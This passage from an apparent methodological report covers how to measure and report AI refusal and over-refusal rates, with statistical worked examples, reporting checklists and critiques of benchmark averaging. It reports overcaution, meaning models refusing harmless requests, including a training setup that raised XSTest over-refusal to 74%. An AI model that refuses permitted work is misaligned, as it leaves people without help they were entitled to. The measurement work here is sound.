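The cards also distinguish the model from the service that customers use. OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely over-refused, and in the same summary mentions its efforts to reduce false positives from its classifiers, the separate programs that block suspected misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states more explicitly that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests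 as a precaution.

Both companies have since released newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card for those models, reports that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks declined. The change presumably made the models refuse more, so a reader would want to see over-refusal rates from before and after it.

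Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* repeats the company's claim that the model had about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks than its predecessor. This relative reduction doesn't show how often the blocks occurred. Users might notice if the share of harmless requests blocked fell from 2% to 0.9%, but hardly anyone would notice a fall from 0.02% to 0.009%.

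### The case for and against private test sets

The main reason to keep a test private is that developers train models on vast amounts of public text, which may include published benchmarks. One participant in the interviews by Li and colleagues argued that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, and he gave each of his datasets an expiration date. That rule is too strict for models that finished training before a prompt appeared, since they cannot have learned from it, but the concern is reasonable for later models, especially on small and famous sets such as AdvBench.

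A private set can also draw on real conversations that a company could not publish without exposing its users. It may be more realistic than the public sets, since *SafetyPrompts* found very few datasets of natural exchanges between people and models.

Finally, a company can write a private test set to match its own policy. For example, a company that wants its model to give legal advice doesn't have to count that advice as a failure.

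The drawback of this last advantage is that a company's score can rise when it relaxes its policy, even if the model has not changed. Suppose 60 of 1,000 responses break the rules, for a safe response rate of 94%. If a new policy permits 20 of those 60, the rate becomes 96%. Outsiders who can see neither the prompts nor the responses cannot tell this from a real improvement. They also cannot compare OpenAI's rate with Anthropic's, because the two companies use different prompts and policies.

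Outside readers can also find mistakes that a benchmark's developers missed. Chouldechova and colleagues needed access to the prompts in an earlier study to show that many of the supposedly harmful ones were harmless. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the correction, but when a test is private, readers depend on the company to discover such errors.

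A developer that checks every new version against the same private set of prompts can gradually fit its models to that set, even if none of the prompts enter the training data. OpenAI partly addresses a related problem in its static jailbreak tests, where half the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. Good results on that half would suggest that Astra learned to resist more than one attacker's style.

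Half of the 16 releases with safety results in the *SafetyPrompts* sample reported results on both private and public tests. If a model improves on its developer's private test but not on a public one, the public test may be saturated, or the improvement may be limited to the developer's own prompts and policy. Outsiders can check for saturation by looking at other models' scores on the public test, but only the developer can fully investigate the second explanation.

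## Reporting standards for refusal evaluations

A company that keeps its test prompts private can still publish how many there were, what settings it used and how often its judge was wrong. Governments, conferences and researchers have written guidance on what an evaluation report should contain. Most of this guidance concerns tests of what a model can do, so developers have to adapt it to report refusal rates.

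### Official guidance

The main US text is NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. The practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released a first draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the NIST notice that came with the draft, adoption is voluntary and the practices are meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems.

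Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. NIST wants evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and it lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. These practices would all suit a refusal benchmark. The draft focuses on measuring capabilities, though NIST adds that many of the practices also apply to other properties of a model's behaviour, such as robustness. NIST also used capability tests as examples in its related work on statistical models, with data from 22 models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asked NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate domain.

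The Princeton researchers want NIST to require several attempts at each item. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times, because a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. The same is true of refusals. Suppose one model always refuses the same ten of 100 harmless prompts, and another refuses each of the 100 one time in ten. Both have an over-refusal rate of 10%, but the first model's developer has ten prompts to investigate, while the second model's users can usually get an answer by asking again.

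*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance for outside evaluators. The Network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, *Best Practice* is the Network's first guidance document of its kind.

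The Network excludes refusal testing from the document's scope, along with tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The document mentions refusals once, as an obstacle to measuring the most a model can do, and says evaluators may need to adjust prompts over several runs to reduce them. This is sensible in a capability test, since a model that declines a chemistry question has not shown whether it knows the answer, but in a refusal test it would remove what the evaluator wants to measure.

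Other parts of the Network's advice apply well to refusal evaluations. Evaluators should score every model with the same criteria and the same grader. They should check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which the Network calls one of the most important differences from human grading. If they change the procedure after seeing early results, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the scores. The Network also recommends comparing a benchmark with existing evaluations of similar attributes, but it does not ask evaluators to run a second benchmark.

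The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security, under which developers must show that others could reproduce their model evaluations and that the results have both internal and external validity. External validity means that test results hold under real conditions. A developer could support the reproducibility of an XSTest score with saved responses and complete settings, but one score on 250 artificial prompts would be weak evidence of external validity.

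*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), offers broader advice. It sets out disclosure principles for evaluators of all kinds, including those whose tests are not automated, so refusal tests should fall within its scope. The post acknowledges that evaluators' disclosure practices vary, and its aims include making results easier to interpret and compare.

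### Checklists from research

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires a checklist of disclosures for each submitted paper. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, describe the checklist as covering items such as the algorithm, the experimental setup and the statistics. These headings are general, so an author could describe an experiment thoroughly and still leave out how often the judge mistakes a warning for a refusal.

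Zhu and Zhang's preregistered study of model judges failed its own stability tests. They found that existing checklists, including the NeurIPS one, require authors to name the model version but not to report how reliably that name identifies the system that produced the results. They note that Anthropic documents that a fixed model ID does not guarantee fixed behaviour. Some providers also return a code meant to identify the system's configuration, but it did not predict how stable the results would be. Zhu and Zhang therefore want authors to report the status of the model's identity alongside the temperature and random seed.

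Their study, which used arithmetic problems, also found that the wording of a judge's instructions can bias its answers. In one version of the experiment, the judge answered A or B, and changing which letter meant "correct" shifted its answers by as much as the difference the researchers were trying to measure. They later asked every question twice, with the letters swapped, and averaged the results. A refusal judge that answers "A" for refusal and "B" for compliance could have the same bias, so authors should publish the judge's exact instructions and not just a description of them.

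Baltes and 21 co-authors wrote their guidelines for software engineering, where researchers use language models to write and assess code. They distinguish what a paper must report from what it should report, and the requirements vary by type of study. They ask for the model's version and configuration, the full prompt design, logs of the interactions and a check of the model's output against human judgement. They also recommend including an open model as a baseline. In a refusal study, later researchers could still rerun the open model after a company has withdrawn its own.

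They have good evidence that the problem is serious. One review they cite examined 85 software engineering papers centred on language models, 18 of which had used OpenAI models and released their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. A second review found at least one pitfall specific to language models in each of 72 papers, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls.

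Baltes and colleagues wrote their own guidelines because those from other disciplines did not meet the specific needs of software engineering. Researchers who study refusal should likewise not expect to adopt the software engineering list unchanged. They may have to report two opposing error rates, and the responses they save could help somebody build a weapon. Software engineering studies seldom raise either problem.

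*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a narrower statistical standard for the same field, under which researchers report the average result, how much results vary between repeated runs, and how precisely they have estimated the average. The last two are easy to confuse. A model's results may vary widely between runs even when thousands of runs have produced a precise average, and a model may look stable only because the researcher ran it just twice.

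### A minimum list for one refusal score

The list of eight items combines the parts of this guidance that suit refusal with the evidence from earlier experiments. It applies to a single score on a single benchmark.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Prompt set, version and exclusions | Removing a few difficult prompts can change the rate |
| Number of prompts and responses in the denominator | Readers can recompute the percentage and notice a wrong denominator |
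| Exact model name and version, test dates and any separate filters | A provider can change the system behind a name, and a filter may be responsible for the refusals |
| System prompt, temperature and length limit | The system prompt alone can more than double a refusal rate |
| Attempts per prompt and the rule for combining them | A model is more likely to fail at least once in five attempts than in one |
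| Judge, its full instructions and its accuracy on human-labelled responses | Different judges can give very different rates for the same responses |
| 95% interval and how the authors calculated it | Readers can tell whether chance could explain a difference |
| Saved responses, or at least their labels | Other researchers can check the score or apply a new judge |

*EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a standard reporting format, found that details needed to reproduce a result are often missing or inconsistent in recent model releases. The evaluator knows most of the items above at the time of the test, but they are hard to recover a year later, when the model may no longer be available.

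The interval needs some care, because refusal rates are often close to 0% or 100%. The usual 95% interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly there. If a model refuses none of 250 harmless prompts, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the researcher knew that the model would never refuse. For pass-or-fail results, Ortin recommends the Wilson interval instead. With an observed rate p, n prompts and z = 1.96, it is:

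[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For zero refusals in 250 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.5%. For five refusals, or 2%, it runs from 0.9% to 4.6%, while the usual formula gives 0.3% to 3.7%. These intervals assume one response per prompt and an accurate judge, and they apply only to prompts like those in the benchmark.

### The list filled in

Suppose a developer wants to report how often an invented model, M-1, refuses the safe prompts in XSTest. The completed list might look like this:

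| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt set | XSTest safe prompts, downloaded on 1 October 2026. Before the test, the developer removed 10 of the 250 because two of three readers thought a refusal would be reasonable |
| Denominator | 240 prompts and 1,200 responses, with notices from a content filter counted as refusals |
| Model | M-1, version of 15 September 2026, tested through the company's public service on 5 and 6 October |
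| Settings | No system prompt, temperature 1, limit of 1,000 tokens |
| Attempts | Five per prompt. A prompt's score is the share of its five responses that are refusals, and the rate is the average over prompts |
| Judge | J-2, an open model on the developer's own computers, with its instructions printed in full. In a random sample of 300 responses, it caught 24 of the 27 refusals that people identified and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 273 responses |
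| Result and interval | 120 of 1,200 responses refused, or 10.0%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 13.3% based on variation between prompts |
| Saved responses | All prompts, responses and labels available for download |

The exclusions could affect the refusal rate, though they look harmless. If M-1 had refused all ten missing prompts every time, the rate on the full set would be 170 out of 1,250, or 13.6%. The developer may well have been right to remove them, since XSTest is supposed to contain prompts that a model should answer. A reader who disagrees can at least see that they were removed and run them separately.

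The rule for combining attempts makes an even larger difference. Suppose that M-1 refused 12 prompts all five times, 10 prompts three or four times, and 19 prompts once or twice. The developer could then report any of these rates from the same 1,200 labels:

| A prompt counts as refused if | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All five responses are refusals | 5.0% |
| At least three are refusals | 9.2% |
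| At least one is a refusal | 17.1% |

The average over all responses, 10.0%, best describes how often a user who asks once will be refused. The highest figure describes how many of the prompts can trigger a refusal. Readers can tell which of these rates the developer has reported only from the entry for attempts.

The interval is fairly wide because the five responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other. A developer who treated all 1,200 responses as independent would report a range from 8.3% to 11.7%, about half as wide as the correct one. The calculation in the table instead treats each prompt's score as a single observation. The standard deviation of the 240 scores is about 26 points, and dividing by √240 gives a standard error of 1.7 points.

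The judge agrees with people on 288 of the 300 sampled responses, but reporting only this 96% accuracy would make it sound better than it is. Nine of the 33 responses it flagged as refusals were not refusals, and a judge that never flagged anything would still be 91% accurate. Readers can use the two separate error rates in the table to correct the measured refusal rate for the judge's mistakes, which lowers it from 10.0% to 7.8%.

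The correction also adds uncertainty, because 300 labelled responses give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. With that uncertainty included, the interval around 7.8% runs from roughly 3% to 12%. The developer could then write that about 8% of M-1's responses to 240 safe XSTest prompts were refusals after correction for judge error, with an interval from 3% to 12%. This sentence fits in an abstract, but it doesn't support claims about other benchmarks.

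The main text doesn't have to include the full list. Baltes and colleagues specify whether each item belongs in the paper or in supplementary material. For a refusal score, the paper needs the rate, the counts, the interval, the main settings and the judge's error rates. The judge's full instructions and the file of 1,200 labels can go elsewhere, provided readers can find them.

### The cost of a full report

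Researchers with small budgets may object that this is too much work for one number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance the number of test items and attempts against their budget. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

Most of the items, such as the date, the denominator and the system prompt, can be reported without running anything extra. The human labels and repeated attempts add the most work. At a minute per response, two people who each label the same 300 responses would need five hours apiece. This is a burden for a student with a dozen benchmarks, but it is modest for a company that makes a claim about a product with millions of users.

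Repeated attempts at the same prompt often add little precision to an average rate. In the example, cutting the number of attempts from five to one would reduce the number of responses by 80% but widen the margin of error only from 3.3 points to 3.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. The Princeton researchers are right that a single run cannot show whether a model behaves consistently. But a developer who claims only an average rate can reasonably use one attempt per prompt and put the freed resources into more prompts or human labels.

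Ortin limits cost by letting the results determine the sample size. The researcher sets a minimum number of runs, a target width for the interval and a maximum budget. After the minimum, the researcher adds runs one at a time until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Suppose the target for each prompt is a 95% Wilson interval no wider than 10 percentage points. A prompt that the model always refuses needs 35 runs, while one that it refuses half the time needs about 380. Fixing the number at 100 would waste money on the first prompt and leave too much uncertainty about the second.

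This method suits claims about particular requests. To estimate a refusal rate over a whole benchmark, the researcher could instead add randomly chosen prompts, with one response to each. An interval four percentage points wide would require about 220 prompts if the model refuses 2% of them, and about 1,500 if it refuses 20%. Many refusal benchmarks have fewer prompts than that, and on those the researcher cannot reach this precision at any budget.

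A small pilot can also save money, as Zhu and Zhang concluded after more than 50,000 requests. For a refusal study, this might mean judging 100 responses twice and reading them by hand before paying for the other 10,000.

### The release of harmful responses

The other objection is to the last item on the list. Good evidence that a model answers dangerous requests includes dangerous answers, and publishing them may help the people whose requests the model should refuse.

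This objection hardly affects tests of over-refusal. Their prompts are harmless, so both the refusals and the answers should usually be safe to publish. Even in a test with harmful prompts, a plain refusal is safe to release. If a model gives harmful help with 25 of 500 requests, the researcher could withhold those responses and publish the other 475.

But judges make mistakes. If the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and all 25 of its flags are correct, it has probably missed about three more, which would be in the published file. The researcher therefore needs to read the responses before releasing them, or release only those that consist entirely of a refusal.

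The danger also varies by model. The GPT-4 responses that Souly and colleagues collected contained nothing useful about explosives, so publishing them would do little harm. A more capable model with its filters switched off might write working instructions, which would justify much tighter control.

Researchers can release labels without the text. For each response, a file would give the prompt number, the attempt number, the judge's label and any human label. Readers could then recompute the rate, calculate an interval, try another rule for combining attempts or leave out a topic. They could also compare two models prompt by prompt, which Beyer and colleagues could not do for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they had only the published totals. A list of the prompts each model failed would have made this possible without revealing anything dangerous.

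Readers who have only the labels cannot check whether they are correct or rescore the responses with a better judge. In a customer service example from Princeton University's comment to NIST, researchers analysed full transcripts and found that the AI agents' most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores did not show. The researchers want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. If this rule were applied strictly to harmful compliance, researchers would have to either publish hazardous text or give up any claim to a meaningful evaluation, so it needs an exception that lets them share such transcripts under supervision instead.

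Under restricted access, the researcher shows the harmful responses only to people who have a good reason to check them and agree not to pass them on. An outside evaluator might read a random sample and publish how many labels were correct. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on AI audits, covers what readers would need to know to trust such a check, including how the auditors were selected and paid, any conflicts of interest, and how much access, time and computing power they had.

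The researcher can also publish a hash of the withheld file, a short code computed from its contents, so that others can detect later changes. Altering a single character of the file will almost certainly change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Zhu and Zhang tied every number in their paper to an archive protected in this way. An auditor who later receives the responses can recompute the hash and confirm that they are the ones behind the published score. The hash cannot prove that the researcher saved every response.

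Some developers also withhold the prompts to keep them out of training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses. Scale AI built it with the NIST centre that issued AI 800-2. That centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Scale has tested about 30 models on DualChem and keeps the data private.

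Withholding the prompts is a more serious problem than withholding harmful answers, because readers cannot judge whether a refusal was appropriate without seeing the request. A developer with a private benchmark can partly solve this by publishing a random sample of the prompts and replacing them in the test with new ones. The sample has to be random because a developer choosing by hand would naturally pick the examples that looked best.

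## How to present results from several benchmarks

A researcher who records every score still has to choose the benchmarks, present the results and decide what to claim if the results conflict. This section uses one example throughout, and both the example and its numbers are invented. A developer says that a new training method improves refusals. To test this, the developer trains one open model with the method, then runs the original and trained versions on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones.

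### Choosing benchmarks in advance

The method improves refusals only if it reduces harmful compliance without causing much more over-refusal, so the developer needs benchmarks that measure both. Related benchmarks add less evidence than independent ones, as the variance calculation showed, so the developer looks for benchmarks that differ in source, topic and judge.

For harmful compliance, the developer picks HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which have different authors and scoring methods. Both have some connection to AdvBench, so the developer also checks for near-duplicates. Pairing either one with SORRY-Bench would be worse, because SORRY-Bench drew on both. The developer leaves out HarmBench's 100 copyright prompts, which partly test what a model has memorized.

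To test for over-refusal, the developer picks XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 500 randomly chosen prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, which a language model wrote. People will judge the XSTest responses, and a language model will judge the OR-Bench ones.

Before running anything, the developer publishes a dated plan. The method is meant to reduce harmful compliance, so the plan names HarmBench as the main benchmark and the other three as checks. It also requires that over-refusal rise by no more than 2 points on either set.

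The plan matters because choosing benchmarks after seeing the results can make a useless method look good. Suppose that a method has no effect, and that the result on each benchmark varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer who runs ten benchmarks and publishes the best four can expect to report an average improvement of about 2.7 points.

In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018), one standard algorithm beat another on average across 66 real classification datasets, but somebody free to choose five of the results could make the weaker algorithm look better. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) includes a mock report, based on genuine results, in which a poor method beats the baseline on all twenty chosen datasets. An outsider would have almost no way to tell whether someone chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

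Benchmarks are only one of the things a researcher can adjust. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists prompts, models, decoding settings, retries, parsing and metrics, and points out that the options multiply. With three options for each of these six, the same experiment has 729 versions.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan, and they can report the change. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of omissions in clinical answers, lists in a table each hypothesis's registered test, the test the researchers ran, and any difference between the two. For one hypothesis, they scored GPT-5.2's empty responses although the plan excluded them. The table also shows that, under the original plan, the data support the hypothesis for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08).

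Another safeguard is to fix the procedure before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 models, registered its full protocol in March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. The developer in the example could promise to repeat the test on the next open model from the same family.

The developer should also report every benchmark it ran, including any it left out of the main analysis. Desai and colleagues left eight benchmarks out of their main analysis but published the correlations for all 56 in an appendix.

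### One row per benchmark

The developer gets these results, with one response per prompt from each version of the model:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Failure rate before and after | Failures fixed / new | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful compliance** | | | | | |
| HarmBench (main) | 300 | HarmBench classifier | 20.0%, 12.0% | 33 / 9 | −8.0 (−12.1 to −3.9) |
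| StrongREJECT | 313 | Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions | 15.0%, 8.9% | 27 / 8 | −6.1 (−9.7 to −2.4) |
| **Over-refusal** | | | | | |
| XSTest | 250 | Human readers | 8.0%, 4.0% | 13 / 3 | −4.0 (−7.1 to −0.9) |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 500 | Another language model | 22.0%, 28.0% | 25 / 55 | +6.0 (+2.5 to +9.5) |

Three benchmarks improve and one gets worse. The settings and the other details on the minimum list can go in an appendix.

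Both versions of the model answered the same prompts, so the developer calculates a paired difference, which depends only on the prompts whose label changed. With n prompts:

difference = (new − fixed) / n

standard error = √(new + fixed − (new − fixed)² / n) / n

For XSTest, the difference is (3 − 13) / 250, or −4.0 points, and the standard error is √15.6 / 250, or 1.6 points. If the developer had treated the two rates as independent, the interval would have included zero (−8.1 to +0.1). Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two rates alone, so the column of fixed and new failures is worth including.

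These intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. *Safety for Whom?*, which trains models to refuse political manipulation, repeated three training recipes with a second random seed. At the same stage of training, XSTest over-refusal differed between seeds by up to 8 points, and the average rate of unsafe responses by up to 2.3 points. The 4-point fall on XSTest and the 6-point rise on OR-Bench in the example could therefore both be due to chance in a single training run. The developer can make a claim about this trained model, but needs several runs to make one about the method.

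Tables should report harmful compliance and over-refusal in separate parts because a method can improve one by making the other much worse. In one configuration tested in *Safety for Whom?*, training cut the average rate of unsafe responses across three benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. If the table had covered only harmful requests, the result would have looked almost perfect.

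A paper that compares many models can plot the two rates against each other, as Al Hasan and Biswas do for OR-Bench. They mark the models that no other model beats on both rates. In the example, the trained model complies with harmful requests less often on HarmBench than the original but over-refuses more often on OR-Bench, so neither version is better on both.

### Explaining a disagreement

The rise on OR-Bench exceeds the plan's 2-point limit, and the whole interval lies above that limit. The developer can't dismiss this result just because the other three benchmarks improved, but can try to find out why the two over-refusal sets gave conflicting results.

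The judges are the easiest explanation to test because the responses already exist. The OR-Bench judge rescores the saved XSTest responses and also counts fewer refusals after training. People label a random sample of OR-Bench responses from both versions, and the judge's error rates are similar before and after. The judges are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The developer next compares topics. Questions about drugs account for 24 of the 30 net additional refusals on OR-Bench, and XSTest has few such questions. The method's training data also contained many harmful requests about drugs, so the model may have learned to refuse the subject too broadly.

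This explanation fits, but the developer found it by searching the results, and searching enough topics will usually turn up some explanation that fits. A better test is to write 200 new harmless questions about drugs and run both versions of the model on them. If the trained model refuses far more of them, the developer can report that training made this model more likely to refuse harmless questions on this topic. If it doesn't, or if the developer can't run the test, the developer should report that over-refusal fell on XSTest and rose on OR-Bench for unknown reasons.

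### Problems with a plain average

A single average would hide all of this. The mean change in failure rate across the four benchmarks is −3.0 points, which looks like a modest success even though the failure rate rose on one of them.

Averages also shrink real differences when some of the benchmarks are saturated, as three of HELM Safety's four refusal datasets are. Suppose two models both pass 95% of the prompts on three saturated datasets, and one passes 70% and the other 50% on a fourth. Their averages are 88.75% and 83.75%, so a 20-point difference on the only dataset that separates them shrinks to 5 points.

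An average can improve even when a model starts refusing many safe prompts. One configuration in *Safety for Whom?* refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, but a plain mean of its four failure rates would have fallen from 20.2% to 18.6%. Three of the benchmarks measured harmful responses and only one measured over-refusal, so the improvements on those three outweighed the rise in over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* avoided this problem by reporting over-refusal separately.

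They did find a different problem in their own code: their script averages whichever benchmark scores are present, and over 100 files of refusal scores were missing for each of the three harmful-request benchmarks. They warn that comparisons should use the same set of benchmarks throughout. The published results of ThinkSafe, the earlier method they built on, show how much a missing score can change the mean. Its unsafe-response rates were 9.14% on HarmBench, 0.32% on StrongREJECT and 7.35% on WildJailbreak, for a mean of 5.6%. The same model's mean would be 3.8% without the HarmBench score and 8.2% without the StrongREJECT score.

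Overlapping benchmarks distort an average too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, notes that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight. Including AdvBench and several sets derived from it in a refusal average similarly gives AdvBench extra weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a rule that makes closely related benchmarks share their weight. The rule helps with duplicates, but no statistical rule can determine how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

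### Combined rankings

Some leaderboards average ranks instead of scores. A saturated dataset then counts as much as any other, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the comparison.

Suppose model A beats model B on two benchmarks and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two more models, C and D, join the leaderboard. They come third and fourth on the first two benchmarks, but on the third they finish between B and A. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither model's responses have changed.

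Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this to voting theory by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. One of these conditions is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third.

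Zhang and Hardt then measured how serious the problem is on existing benchmarks. A benchmark's diversity is the extent to which its tasks rank models differently. Its sensitivity is how far the combined ranking can move after a change that should not matter. They changed benchmarks that average scores by replacing some of a task's labels with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. They changed benchmarks that average win rates by adding weaker models.

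More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that average win rates, using the study's main measure of ranking distance. On the very diverse OpenLLM leaderboard, one model could move by 86% of the length of the ranking. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank models similarly, the largest move was 33%.

These are worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes and allowed up to about 99% of a task's labels to be random. When they kept at least half of the labels, a model on OpenLLM could still move by 45%. Their plots also include artificial benchmarks with identical or random tasks, which probably strengthen the correlations. None of the benchmarks that average scores tests refusal, but the same reasoning applies to refusal benchmarks. Researchers have good reason to choose different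 kinds, because they catch different failures, but should expect a combined ranking to be fragile.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, because Arrow's result covers every possible pattern of rankings and real benchmarks may have more structure. If researchers can line up the models so that each measure has one best position and ranks models lower the farther they are from it, a majority vote between each pair of models gives a consistent ranking. In tests on a general knowledge benchmark with measures such as accuracy and speed, this structure held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 settings (41%).

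Refusal benchmarks might well have this structure. If models can be ordered from permissive to cautious, the more cautious models score higher on harmful-request sets and the more permissive ones score higher on over-refusal sets. A vote across two harmful-request sets and one over-refusal set would then always rank the most cautious model first, and reversing the numbers would put the most permissive first. The ranking would be consistent, but it would depend entirely on how many benchmarks of each kind the researcher picked.

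### Alternatives to a single average

The simplest alternative is to publish no combined score. With four benchmarks, readers can read every row, so a combined score saves them little effort.

If a paper does need an average, the researcher can recalculate it with each benchmark left out in turn:

| Benchmark left out | Mean change in failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | −3.0 points |
| HarmBench | −1.4 points |
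| StrongREJECT | −2.0 points |
| XSTest | −2.7 points |
| OR-Bench | −6.0 points |

The average improves in every row, but the size of the improvement varies by more than a factor of four and doubles when OR-Bench is left out. For over-refusal alone, the mean change is +1.0 points, but it becomes +6.0 without XSTest and −4.0 without OR-Bench. Because the sign depends on which benchmark is left out, these two benchmarks cannot support any claim about average over-refusal.

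Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, adds two similar checks: the share of benchmarks on which the winner wins, and the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. Oh also counts how many benchmarks must be removed to reverse the result. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of the three checks.

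The method in the example passes all three checks at Oh's default thresholds. It wins on 75% of the benchmarks, the average gap is 0.48 standard deviations, and reversing the result would require removing two of the four benchmarks. Such checks are limited when a set of benchmarks mixes harmful compliance with over-refusal, because three wins can outweigh a serious loss. Applied to over-refusal alone, the same checks show no advantage for the method.

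A more ambitious option is a hierarchical model, which assumes that the method's true effect varies across benchmarks around an overall mean. It estimates the mean, the variation and the effect on each benchmark together, and pulls extreme results from small benchmarks towards the mean. Hardy and colleagues use such a model to separate differences between AI models that persist across benchmarks from advantages that appear on only one.

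This approach needs more than a few benchmarks. With only XSTest and OR-Bench, a standard calculation gives an average effect on over-refusal of +1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −62.5 to +64.5. The interval is this wide because two results give almost no information about how much the effect varies.

A researcher can narrow the uncertainty interval by adding assumptions about the likely size of the effects. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends hierarchical models partly because they can include prior information, which reduces the influence of noise from a small task. But Hardy and colleagues caution that when data are scarce, such assumptions can produce an estimate without supplying the missing evidence. With four benchmarks, the estimate would depend mostly on the assumptions.

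### Multiple tests

Every extra benchmark is another chance for a false positive. If a method has no effect and the developer tests it on five independent benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

About half of these false alarms would look like improvements, so the developer would have roughly a 12% chance of seeing the useless method appear to work on at least one benchmark.

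The plan solves much of this problem. HarmBench is the named main benchmark, so its result needs no correction. If the developer had named none, all four results would need one. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with increasingly lenient thresholds. It stops at the first failure. The p-values here come from exact tests on the fixed and new failures:

| Benchmark | p-value | Holm's threshold |
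|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0003 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 |
| OR-Bench | 0.001 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.002 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 |
| XSTest | 0.021 | 0.05 |

All four results pass, including the harmful one. The simpler Bonferroni correction holds every result to 0.0125, and XSTest would fail it.

The verdict can therefore depend on both the correction and which tests the researcher groups together. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, the verdict on one result changed when the researchers narrowed the family from all their tests to the main ones. They preferred the narrower family but reported three versions so readers could judge for themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) usefully defines a family as a set of tests among which a researcher could have chosen a winner. By this definition, the family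 includes benchmarks that the developer ran but did not publish. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the same principle by correcting for all 36 comparisons among nine models, even though its creators highlight only eight of them.

Corrections for multiple comparisons protect readers from false claims of success, and the developer should not use them to dismiss signs of a problem. If the p-value for OR-Bench had been 0.03, it would not have been significant after the Bonferroni correction, but the developer should still have reported a 6-point rise in over-refusal in the abstract.

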